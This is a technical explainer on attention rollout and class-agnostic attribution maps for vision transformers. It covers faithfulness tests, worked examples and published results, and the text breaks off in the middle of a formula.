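# Class specificity and randomization sanity checks for vision transformer attention maps

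## What attention rollout computes and what the checks ask of it

Attention rollout produces a heatmap over an image that a vision transformer has classified. A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and repeatedly mixes information between them, with numbers called attention weights controlling the mixing. Rollout combines the attention weights of the whole network into one score per square. The result is an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each image region by its importance to a model's output. People often read it as showing why the model chose a particular class.

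Researchers dispute that interpretation. Some object that the map is the same whichever class is being explained. Others have tested whether the map depends on what the model learned in training and whether it highlights the right object. The answers depend on a short calculation and on where in the network its inputs come from.

### How a vision transformer classifies an image

The transformer is a design from language processing that works on sequences of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into non-overlapping squares called patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image with patches 16 pixels wide gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. The model multiplies each patch's raw pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's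 position. The result is a token, which has 768 entries in ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three model sizes.

The model adds one more token, written [CLS] for "class", bringing the total to 197. This token starts from the same learned values for every image, so it initially contains no information about the image.

These tokens go through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-Base. The first half of each layer is self-attention, the only place where information moves from one token to another. For every token the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the vectors' length d, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The outcome is a set of positive weights that sum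 to 1. The layer then averages the value vectors of all tokens using those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is

attention matrix = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = attention matrix × V.

Row i of the attention matrix lists the shares that token i draws from each token, itself included.

Each layer runs several copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. ViT-Base has twelve heads per layer. The layer joins their outputs, projects them back to full length with another learned matrix, and adds the result to the token's old vector. This addition is the residual connection, and it carries the token's earlier content forward regardless of what the token draws from the others. The second half of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token separately and also has a residual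 connection around it.

After the last layer, the classifier head converts the final [CLS] vector into one raw score per class, called a logit. A softmax over the logits gives the class probabilities. The head does not use the final patch tokens, so a patch can affect the prediction only through information that reaches the [CLS] token, directly or through other patches. Individual classes first enter the computation in the head, after the model has computed every attention weight.

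### From attention weights to a heatmap

ViT-Base computes about 5.6 million attention weights for a single image (twelve layers, twelve heads per layer and 197 by 197 weights per head). The simplest way to make a heatmap from them is last-layer [CLS] attention, which keeps only the [CLS] row of the final layer. It drops the entry for [CLS] itself, arranges the remaining 196 numbers as a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

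In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) showed attention maps from individual heads of a model trained without labels. The maps closely followed the outlines of objects. A network can therefore produce a sharp, object-shaped attention map even when it has no class decision to explain.

The last layer's attention weights alone can be misleading, though. By that layer, the vector at one patch's position contains information from many other patches, so a large weight on that position does not show that the patch itself contributed much. Attention rollout is meant to trace this mixing back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed it for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, and it has four steps.

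First, average the attention matrices of a layer over its heads; call the average W. Next, account for the residual connection. If the token vectors entering a layer are V, the vectors leaving the attention step are roughly V + WV, which equals (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Halving W + I makes each row sum to 1 again:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Then multiply these matrices across the L layers, with the last layer on the left:

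R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁.

Finally, read the [CLS] row of R and lay it out as a grid, as before.

Abnar and Zuidema treat each entry of A as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another in one layer. The proportions multiply along a chain of tokens through the layers. Multiplying the layers' matrices sums these products over all chains that connect a given patch to [CLS], which gives the total that reaches [CLS] from that patch.

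The example network has two layers and three tokens: [CLS] and two patches, a and b. Entries are always listed in the order [CLS], a, b.

| Row | Attention W | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Layer 1, a | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.9, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, b | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | (0, 0.3, 0.7) |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |

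Three chains lead from patch a to the final [CLS] token. The chain through [CLS] in the middle contributes 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the chain through a contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chain through b contributes 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, for a total of 0.42. The same sum is 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.22 for b and 0.36 for [CLS] itself. The rollout row, in the order [CLS], a, b, is therefore (0.36, 0.42, 0.22).

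Last-layer attention would have scored patch a three times as high as patch b (0.6 against 0.2). Under rollout, the ratio falls below two to one, mostly because [CLS] had already attended equally to both patches in layer 1 and the residual connection carried that forward.

Some papers leave out the halving. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write rollout with W + I, and Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, add the identity in the same way in a method they build on rollout. Since W + I = 2A, this doubles every entry at each layer. The example becomes (1.44, 1.68, 0.88), but the picture is unchanged after rescaling the colours.

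Changing the mixture does change the ratio of a to b. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) uses αW + (1 − α)I with an adjustable α. At α = 1, which leaves out the identity, the example gives (0.04, 0.68, 0.28) and the ratio rises to about 2.4. Two papers that both report "attention rollout" may therefore show somewhat different maps.

All versions of rollout ignore the MLPs and treat every head as equally important. They also ignore the value vectors, so a weight of 0.6 on a patch whose value vector is close to zero counts for more than a weight of 0.2 on a patch whose value vector is large. As Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) point out in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, rollout uses the matrices that route information through the model, but the model itself does not average them over heads or multiply them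 across layers.

Abnar and Zuidema warned readers about their "many simplifying assumptions". Their evidence for rollout was encouraging but narrow. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, blanked out the input words one at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 test sentences, final-layer attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with those changes, and rollout had 0.71. On a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the maps with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for attention and 0.13 for rollout.

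The verb task also has only two possible answers, whose probabilities sum to 1. Any word that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so a map that ignores the class loses only the sign of each word's effect. In an image classifier with a thousand classes, a patch can change each class's probability by a different amount, so a map that ignores the class can lose more than the sign.

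The first vision transformer paper applied rollout to images within months of the method's introduction. Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged the heads of their 24-layer ViT-Large, multiplied the matrices and printed the resulting maps, some as representative examples and others as a random selection. Their brief description of the procedure does not mention the identity matrix. They concluded from looking at the maps that the model "attends to image regions that are semantically relevant for classification". This is a claim about where attention goes, but it is easily mistaken for a claim about why the model chose its answer.

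Attention rollout applies to fewer models than its popularity suggests. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) benchmarked attribution methods on seven transformer models but could apply rollout to only one, the plain ViT-Base. The six newer models have no [CLS] token connected to every patch, so there is no [CLS] row to read.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the perturbation test

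A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's output, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that conflating the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks convincing but does not reflect how the model reached the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

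A map can be faithful to the model and still look wrong to a person when the model relies on something a person would not. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that detects cows by the grass around them. A faithful map for that classifier highlights the grass, so a reader could mistake a misleading map that covers the cow for the correct one. In medicine, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) observe in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a heatmap can overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image, even though the model did not use the lesion as evidence.

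People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it, but not whether it is faithful, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, most commonly with a perturbation test, in which they remove image regions in the order of their scores and measure how the output changes.

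Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, describe a typical masking test for a vision transformer. They rank the patches by their score in the map and mask them in steps of five percentile points, replacing the masked patches with the median pixel value of the training images. After each step they record the probability of the target class, the class whose score the map is meant to explain. They plot this probability against the share of the image masked and summarize the result with the area under the curve (AUC).

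If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early and the area should be small when the highest-scoring patches are removed first, and the probability should stay high for longer and the area should be large when the lowest-scoring patches are removed first. Some papers combine the two areas. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes all 196 patches one by one in each order and subtracts the first area from the second. For rollout on ImageNet, the standard photograph dataset for this work, the result is 0.474 − 0.205, or about 0.27. Petsiuk and colleagues popularized a related pair of measures, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the top-scoring pixels first. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores those pixels first, so a larger area is better.

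The effect of masking is hard to interpret because masking also makes the image unusual. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier may label an oval region pasted onto a blank canvas as a balloon. A fall in probability can therefore come from the lost evidence or from the unusual look of the masked area, and how much each contributes depends on what fills that area.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters on breast scans. When they blacked out patches, the best map reached a deletion area of 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for a random ordering of patches. When they instead removed the patches from the transformer's attention computation, which requires no fill-in, the best maps scored 0.336, far better than the random ordering's 0.512. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine fill-in choices on a vision transformer and concluded that deletion depends too much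 on the choice to be reliable. Jia and colleagues found that their ranking of models and maps reversed when they filled with blur instead of zeros.

Plausibility and perturbation scores need not agree either. Ayyar and colleagues measured both on photographs of Mexican buildings, using recordings of where people looked. AttnLRP, a method that traces a class score backwards through the network, matched the viewers' gaze less well than rollout did (0.615 against 0.702 on one measure of agreement). It scored slightly better than rollout on deletion (0.315 against 0.345) but much worse on insertion (0.552 against 0.848). Scores vary a lot between images, so the small deletion gap is weak evidence, but the two halves of what is supposedly one faithfulness test still ranked the methods in opposite orders. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls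 faithfulness "an open validation problem", and that seems right for image heatmaps.

### Three checks and three positions

Researchers also test attention maps with three checks that are simpler to state than perturbation. In the class check, they keep the image and model fixed, change the target class, and see whether the map changes and whether the change is correct. In the randomization check, they replace some or all of the trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. In the localization check, they compare the map with a human label of the object's location.

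The randomization check is often called a sanity check, meaning a minimum requirement for any explanation of a trained model. Rollout's formula doesn't include a class, so we know before running the class check that the map will be the same for every class. Researchers call such a map class-agnostic.

People who agree on this arithmetic draw different conclusions from it. Chefer and colleagues hold that a map that cannot vary with the class cannot explain why the model chose one class over another. Kibria and Lafond, who keep using rollout for bird photographs with a single labelled object, hold that a class-agnostic map is still useful for a different purpose, showing where in the image the model's attention is concentrated. A third view is that the randomization test is a poor test of faithfulness, because a map may change or stay the same under random weights for reasons that have little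 to do with faithfulness.

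## The case that a map blind to the class cannot explain the class

A photograph of a dog beside a cat contains evidence for both "dog" and "cat". Chefer and colleagues want the maps for the two answers to differ, and they object that rollout's map is "fixed given an input sample, regardless of the target class". They also describe reducing an attention head to the products of its queries and keys as "myopic".

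Böhle, Fritz and Schiele reach the same view in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023), where they build an alternative called the B-cos transformer. For any one image, its whole computation reduces to a single matrix multiplication, which gives an exact explanation for each class. They compare these explanations with attention maps from the same model and conclude that the attention maps are "inherently agnostic to the choice of logit". *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) starts from the same criticism.

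### Why the class cannot enter the map

The proof is short. Call the image x, and let θ stand for all the trained weights below the classifier head. Each layer computes its attention weights from the tokens that enter it, and those tokens depend only on x and θ. The rollout product is therefore

R(x, θ) = A_L(x, θ) × … × A₁(x, θ).

From the final [CLS] vector z(x, θ), the head then computes, for each class c,

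logit_c = w_c · z(x, θ) + b_c.

The class index c appears in w_c and b_c, neither of which appears in R, so R is the same for every target class. Replacing the head also leaves R unchanged. For example, shuffling the head's rows could make a model that predicted "dog" predict "toaster" without changing any rollout map. The same reasoning applies to last-layer [CLS] attention and any other map built only from attention weights.

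The proof applies to a model that has finished training. During training, the error signal passes through the head into the layers below, so θ reflects the classes the model learned to separate. Training on different labels would generally give different maps. A rollout map can therefore depend heavily on the set of classes but stay the same whichever of them the user asks about.

Rollout's maps are class-agnostic because it stops before the head. Any method that did so would return one map per image, even if it modeled every connection and every MLP perfectly. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust*, instead attribute rollout's noisy, class-agnostic maps to its neglect of residual connections and of the nonlinear functions in the MLPs. However, rollout does account for residual connections, crudely, through the identity matrix.

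The B-cos model makes the gap visible. Its logits are W(x)x, where

W(x) = W_class × (W_MLP,L × W_att,L) × … × (W_MLP,1 × W_att,1) × W_tokens.

Row k of W(x), multiplied entry by entry with the image, gives each pixel's contribution to the logit of class k. Böhle and colleagues point out that rollout is the same matrix product with W_class, W_MLP and W_tokens replaced by identity matrices and W_att replaced by averaged attention. W_class has one row for each class, so rollout, which replaces it with an identity matrix, has no row for class k.

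The effect appears in a composite picture of a black swan, a forklift, a digital clock and a lion. The positive contributions in the B-cos maps total 13.6 for the swan, 7.0 for the clock, 5.2 for the lion and 3.3 for the forklift, while the attention maps are identical for all four. An ordinary vision transformer has no exact matrix of this kind, so its attention maps cannot be compared with an equally clean reference.

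### A dog, a cat and two heads

Suppose a model has one attention layer and an image has two patches, one showing a dog and the other a cat. The [CLS] token puts 0.6 of its attention on the dog patch and 0.4 on the cat patch. Their value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving out the residual connection and the MLP, the final [CLS] vector is

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4).

The classifier head has weights (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "cat". Each logit is then exactly the sum of one term per patch.

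| | Dog patch | Cat patch | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map, for either class | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Contribution to "dog" | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Contribution to "cat" | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The model's predicted probability for "dog" is about 60%. Setting the cat patch's value vector to zero would raise it to about 77%, so the cat patch lowers the probability of "dog". Yet the cat patch's score in the map is two thirds of the dog patch's. Explaining "cat" instead of "dog" reverses the sign of every contribution but leaves the map unchanged. Mixing in the identity matrix would halve both attention scores without changing their ratio.

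The attention map is right for some heads. A class "pet" with the weights (1, 1) would get +0.6 from the dog patch and +0.4 from the cat patch, exactly as in the attention map. In this simple model, attention matches contribution whenever a unit of attention adds the same amount to the logit on either patch. That could hold for every class at once only if the two patches were interchangeable to the head, in which case the model could not use them to tell dogs from cats.

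### Evidence for a class and evidence against it

The minus signs in the table lead to another objection, which applies even when the target class stays fixed. Rollout only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, so it can give a patch a low score but cannot mark it as evidence against a class.

Chefer and colleagues add that rollout can give a patch a high score even when its contributions cancel. Suppose two heads each put a weight of 0.5 on the same patch. Through one head the patch adds 0.5 to the dog logit, and through the other it subtracts 0.5. The patch has no net effect on the logit, but rollout averages the two weights and scores it 0.5.

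Böhle and colleagues argue that attention maps are not class-specific because they cannot separate positive from negative contributions. But a map can have either failing without the other. It could contain both positive and negative values and still be the same for every class, or it could change with the class and never go below zero.

The usual fix is to add class information through a gradient, which measures how much the target class's logit would change if an attention weight rose slightly. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiply each attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. They then combine the layers as rollout does. In the example, the gradient of the dog logit is +1 for the weight on the dog patch and −1 for the weight on the cat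 patch. The products are +0.6 and −0.4, so the patch scores are (0.6, 0) for "dog". The scores for "cat" are (0, 0.4). An earlier method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf has the same form but multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight.

This fully answers the first complaint but only partly answers the second. The cat patch no longer gets credit for "dog", but it scores zero, as an empty patch of wall would, so the map still doesn't show that the cat counted against the answer. Negative values appear only after the gradient adds class information. Plain rollout therefore has none to remove, although *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes the clipping as removing "the negative contributions that make plain rollout ambiguous".

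### Methods that take a class and hardly react to it

A method can accept a target class and still return nearly the same map for every class. Chefer and colleagues call such methods "practically class-agnostic", in contrast to rollout and last-layer attention, which they call "class-agnostic by definition". Their main example of a practically class-agnostic method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the target class's score and distributes it backwards through the layers, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution.

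Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019) found an extreme case in convolutional networks, an older design that scans images with small filters. They used a variant of LRP that keeps only positive contributions to explain two classes, "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel", for the same image. With both maps rescaled to between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371.

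This variant multiplies a chain of matrices with no negative entries, one for each layer, and the class enters only through the vector at the start of the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying C by any starting vector v gives c(γᵀv), which is the same pattern c times a single number. Only that number depends on the class, and rescaling the colours removes it. Real networks have finitely many layers, so they only approach this limit.

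Gradient-weighted rollout also multiplies non-negative matrices, but its matrices change with the class, so the proof does not count against it in the same way.

To show the difference on a vision transformer, Chefer and colleagues ran six methods on two photographs, one of a dog and a cat and the other of an elephant and a zebra. They ran each method once for each animal. Rollout, last-layer attention, LRP and partial LRP (which uses LRP only to weight the heads of the last layer) gave much the same map for both animals in a photograph. Grad-CAM, which in their adaptation weights the last layer's [CLS] attention by class gradients, gave different maps, but they call these "not convincing" in the caption. Their own method highlighted the right animal each time. More images in the supplement show the same outcome.

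Rollout's formula doesn't use the class, so the figure only illustrates that its maps must be the same for every class. The figure is more informative about LRP, whose maps could have differed between classes. But it shows only a few images, chosen for a paper that proposes a competing method, and the scores that paper reports across ImageNet are better evidence.

In the same supplement, Chefer and colleagues report that partial LRP, applied to film reviews, highlighted both positive and negative words from the same sentence, whichever verdict it was explaining. They believe this raised its score, because the human annotators had marked whole sentences. A method can therefore score higher against human labels by ignoring the class.

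The B-cos results also pose a problem for this position. Böhle and colleagues tested several methods that can be applied to a trained model, including Grad-CAM and others that use the gradient of the target class. Rollout, which is blind to the class, did best of these on B-cos transformers in both localization and perturbation tests, although the model's built-in explanation did far better. Blindness to the class is a real defect, but the class-specific methods had worse defects on these models.

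### When only the predicted class matters

Most people who look at a heatmap want to know about the answer the model gave. Each image then has one target class, as with Kibria and Lafond's bird photographs, so it doesn't matter that the map would be the same for classes nobody asks about.

Suppose the head's weights for "dog" in the example stay at (1, −1), but those for "cat" change to (−1, 3). The dog logit is still 0.2, and the cat logit is now −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6, so the model answers "cat". The map for the predicted class is still (0.6, 0.4), with its peak on the dog patch, which lowers the cat logit by 0.6. Two models can thus give different answers to the same photograph and have identical maps for their predicted classes. Jia and colleagues, who use and defend rollout, accept that it estimates each token's contribution to [CLS] regardless of which logit is highest.

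A question about the predicted class often involves a second class. Someone who asks why the model said "dog" may mean "dog rather than wolf", and pointing to fur that supports both answers that question poorly. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) tests a contrastive form of gradient-weighted rollout, which replaces the gradient of the logit with that of the class probability. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, this gradient depends on the competing classes as well. The review found that the change gave more detailed maps in some cases but made little difference for a picture of sushi and ramen, where one class dominated and many others had probabilities near 5%.

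*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures how often attention points to evidence against the predicted answer. The test removes the word or image region with the largest score and records the model's confidence in its original answer. If the score was positive and the confidence rises, the result counts as a violation. The table gives the share of violations for two text datasets (Yelp reviews and AG News articles) and for VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs.

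| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × size of gradient, sign dropped | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient only | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

On the photograph questions, removing the region with the most attention made the model more confident in 40% of cases. The sign objection therefore still applies when only the predicted class is considered. Liu and colleagues also found that standard perturbation measures did not detect this problem. Those measures remove many regions at once, and the regions ranked just below the top one usually did support the answer, which hid the error.

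They take the table as evidence that an explanation needs signs. The third row complicates this, because its scores are never negative, like those of attention alone, but it has at least a third fewer violations on every dataset. Part of the problem with attention must be that its top region often matters little, so removing it is about as likely to raise the confidence slightly as to lower it. The test counts a rise of any size, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the region strongly opposed the answer.

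The gradient does not fully solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues report that its violation ratio is 14% higher on transformers than on simpler attention models. They did not test vision transformers that classify images, where the violation rate may well be lower. One of their examples is a review that praises "good service" and complains of "horrible garbage", so it contains strong evidence on both sides. A photograph of a single bird against the sky contains much less that could count against the right answer.

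## The case that a class-agnostic map answers a different question

The [CLS] token finishes collecting information from the patches before the classifier head computes its logits. We can therefore ask, without mentioning a class, which patches supplied most of that information. Each image has only one final [CLS] vector, so the question has one answer per image. On this view, a map of the model's internal routing should be the same for "dog", "cat" and every other class.

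Abnar and Zuidema took this view only in part. They offered rollout as a "diagnostic tool for visualization and debugging", but also wrote that it approximates how input tokens contribute to a predicted output, which is a claim about the prediction. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, separate the two claims. They trained transformers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, and used rollout only to describe how attention passes information between the measurements.

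They also compared rollout's ranking of the measurements with approximate SHAP values, which estimate each measurement's effect on the prediction. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their top six measurements, depending on the model's depth, but the correlation across all 72 was close to zero. These models output a single number, so the disagreement cannot arise because rollout is class-agnostic. Either routing differs from effect on the output, or rollout measures routing badly.

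### Rollout on wafer maps

Jia and colleagues give the most developed defence of rollout as a routing map for images. Their "native-readout hypothesis" is that a map will do better on perturbation tests the closer its calculation is to the way the model reaches its decision. They consider rollout close because it uses the matrices that carry information to [CLS], and Grad-CAM more distant because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

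Their main dataset, WM-811K, has 172,950 labelled wafer maps, which are pictures of silicon discs with the working and faulty chips marked. Each label names one of eight defect patterns or "none". They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and DenseNet121) and two transformers (ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny, which has no [CLS] token) from scratch, three times each. They ran deletion and insertion tests on 594 images per model, filling removed pixels with zeros and tracking the probability of the predicted class.

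| Model and map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.511 |

ViT-Tiny's deletion score was almost the same (0.216) on the 140 images that all four models classified correctly. This check matters because ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four, and a weaker classifier might rely on fewer pixels.

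Grad-CAM was a weak baseline, however, because it did about as well as deleting pixels in random order on both convolutional networks. The controls on ViT-Tiny are more informative. The table also includes deletion scores from a second dataset, MVTec AD, where the task is to classify photographs of manufactured objects and materials as good or defective.

| Map on ViT-Tiny | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
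|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.480 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not tested |
| Last-layer [CLS] attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

(On the wafer maps, the rollout and last-layer scores average three training runs. The others come from a single run, in which rollout scored 0.221.)

Rollout clearly beat random order on the wafers, and tracing attention through all the layers helped. The Grad-CAM control may be uninformative because the head ignores the final patch tokens. The gradient at those tokens is therefore zero, and a Grad-CAM map computed there would be empty. One of the study's figures does show a blank Grad-CAM map for this model.

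RISE did much better than rollout. RISE blacks out random parts of the image 4,000 times and scores each region by the target class's probability when that region is visible. The deletion test also blacks out pixels, which gives RISE a built-in advantage, but a gap this large suggests that rollout misses much of what the prediction depends on.

On MVTec AD, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four models' main maps. Jia and colleagues suggest that attention in a model pretrained on other images aligns only partly with the new task. A blacked-out square may also look like a defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high regardless of the map. The result comes from one training run, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Even on the wafers, rollout scored best only with the zero fill. With blur it scored 0.693, worse than the 0.559 for Grad-CAM on ResNet18.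 Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a property of a combination of model, map and perturbation, and they do not claim that rollout is best in general.

The deletion test also doesn't match the routing claim. It measures the predicted class's probability as patches are removed, but [CLS] may collect a lot of information from patches that the classification head doesn't use. A poor deletion score therefore doesn't refute a routing claim. A direct test would remove a patch and measure how far the final [CLS] vector moves. Jia and colleagues did not run that test, change the target class, or randomize the weights.

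### One bird per photograph

Jia and colleagues also left out class-specific versions of rollout. Kibria and Lafond included one, although their main aim was to compare two ways of training. Using CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, they trained one copy of ViT-Base to classify the birds and another to caption them, then fine-tuned both as classifiers. They kept rollout because each photograph has one labelled bird, and paired it with a gradient-weighted map to separate general attention patterns from class-specific ones.

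Their gradient-weighted map uses little class information because it multiplies each head's whole attention matrix by a single number, the average gradient over that matrix. The target class can change how much weight a head gets, but not which patches it attends to most. The scores below are areas under the masking curves for the classification-trained models.

| Model and map | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) |
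|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, rollout | 0.120 | 0.782 |
| ViT-Base, gradient-weighted | 0.176 | 0.772 |
| ViT-Large, rollout | 0.181 | 0.751 |
| ViT-Large, gradient-weighted | 0.143 | 0.769 |

Rollout won both tests on ViT-Base and lost both on ViT-Large, and the caption-trained models showed the same pattern. A method can therefore leave out the class without performing worse on single-object images, but we can't count on that.

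The comparison between training methods gave the same result under both maps. Caption training made the model more sensitive to losing its top-scoring regions and reduced the share of the map on the background. Class-agnostic maps suit this kind of comparison between models, which covers thousands of images and does not require explaining a model's answer on any one of them.

The argument is weaker for a single photograph, because a reader may still want to know why the model chose one species over another. The map is imprecise even as a guide to spatial focus, because 61% of rollout's total score fell on the background on the classification-trained ViT-Base.

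### Choosing patches for another model

In *Attention-aware Semantic Communications for Collaborative Inference*, Im, Kwon and colleagues (2024) used attention maps for a task that doesn't require them to be class-specific. A small device runs DeiT-Tiny, a lightweight vision transformer, and sends only the patches with high last-layer [CLS] attention to a server, where a larger model classifies them. The system cut the data sent by 68% and reached 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.8% for the server model on full images. Part of the saving came from images that the small model was confident enough to classify alone.

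In one example, DeiT-Tiny mistook a white shark for a hammerhead, but the patches it selected let the server answer correctly. This fits the routing view, since the map was useful even though the predicted class was wrong. However, a class-specific map for "hammerhead" might well have highlighted the same shark.

Im and colleagues also tried rollout in 2024. It chose better patches when the device could send very few, and worse ones when the server needed to come close to full accuracy. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, looked for the reason in DeiT-Tiny's individual layers. Attention from [CLS] was noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the main object in the middle layers, and drifted towards parts of the background in the last ones. Last-layer attention has the drift, and full rollout accumulates the early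 noise. Their layer-selective rollout drops the first six of the twelve layers:

R = A₁₂ × A₁₁ × … × A₇.

They tested it by sending 60, 80 or 100 of the 196 patches to a much larger server model. Starting at layer 7 worked best overall. In their main operating range, the shortened product beat last-layer attention, full rollout and even gradient-weighted attention. With larger models on the device, it roughly matched gradient-weighted attention and still beat the other two. They chose the starting layer using the same accuracy measure as in the comparison, which may slightly inflate the method's results.

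This result casts some doubt on the claim that rollout tracks routing. The shortened product describes how [CLS] draws on the tokens that enter layer 7. Reading it as a map of the image assumes that each token still represents its own patch after six layers of mixing, and Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout to avoid that assumption. If rollout tracked the early mixing well, dropping the first six layers should have made the map worse.

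A defender of full rollout can reply that the score measures the accuracy of the server's model, not DeiT-Tiny's. The server starts again from pixels, so its accuracy depends on receiving the patches that show the object. DeiT-Tiny's early layers may still mix patches the way rollout describes. The score is therefore strong evidence that full rollout selects patches poorly, but only indirect evidence that it misdescribes how information moves through DeiT-Tiny.

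### Models trained without classes

The routing view seems most natural for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. If such a model has no classifier head, it makes no choice of "dog" for us to explain, but we can still ask what its [CLS] token collects. *EDIT* (2025) notes that [CLS] attention maps have been widely used since DINO, the self-supervised model whose maps followed the outlines of objects.

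In its successor DINOv2, however, [CLS] also attends to a few background patches whose token vectors have grown unusually long. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) follows these patches through the layers. They first draw heavily on [CLS], most strongly in layers 16 and 17. Their vectors grow, and [CLS] starts attending to them, only from layer 17 onward. [CLS] probably already had some of the information it gets from them. Last-layer attention would attribute that information to the background patches, whereas rollout can at least trace part of it back to its source.

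*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a case that rollout cannot handle. An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content. In some early and middle layers of DINOv2, the sinks' value vectors are less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting those values to zero hardly changed the final patch vectors, but removing the attention to the sink was much more disruptive. The likely reason is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head that adds almost nothing must still assign its attention to some token. Rollout records this attention as a large transfer of information.

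The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sinks also occur in other vision transformers, usually on background patches with little information. Adding spare "register" tokens moves the sinks onto those tokens but does not eliminate them. A map can then look cleaner simply because the image grid leaves the registers out.

Larger models may be more prone to the problem. Im and colleagues found in 2024 that DeiT-Base selected worse patches than the less accurate DeiT-Tiny because it put more attention on the background. In the bird study, the share of rollout's map on the background rose from 61% with ViT-Base to 69% with ViT-Large, while the gradient-weighted map's share fell from 69% to 65%. Sinks could explain why rollout lost its lead on the larger model, but Kibria and Lafond did not check for them.

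### What a routing claim needs

With attention weights αⱼ and value vectors vⱼ, the length of one head's output for the [CLS] token is

Σⱼ αⱼ × ‖vⱼ‖ × cos θⱼ,

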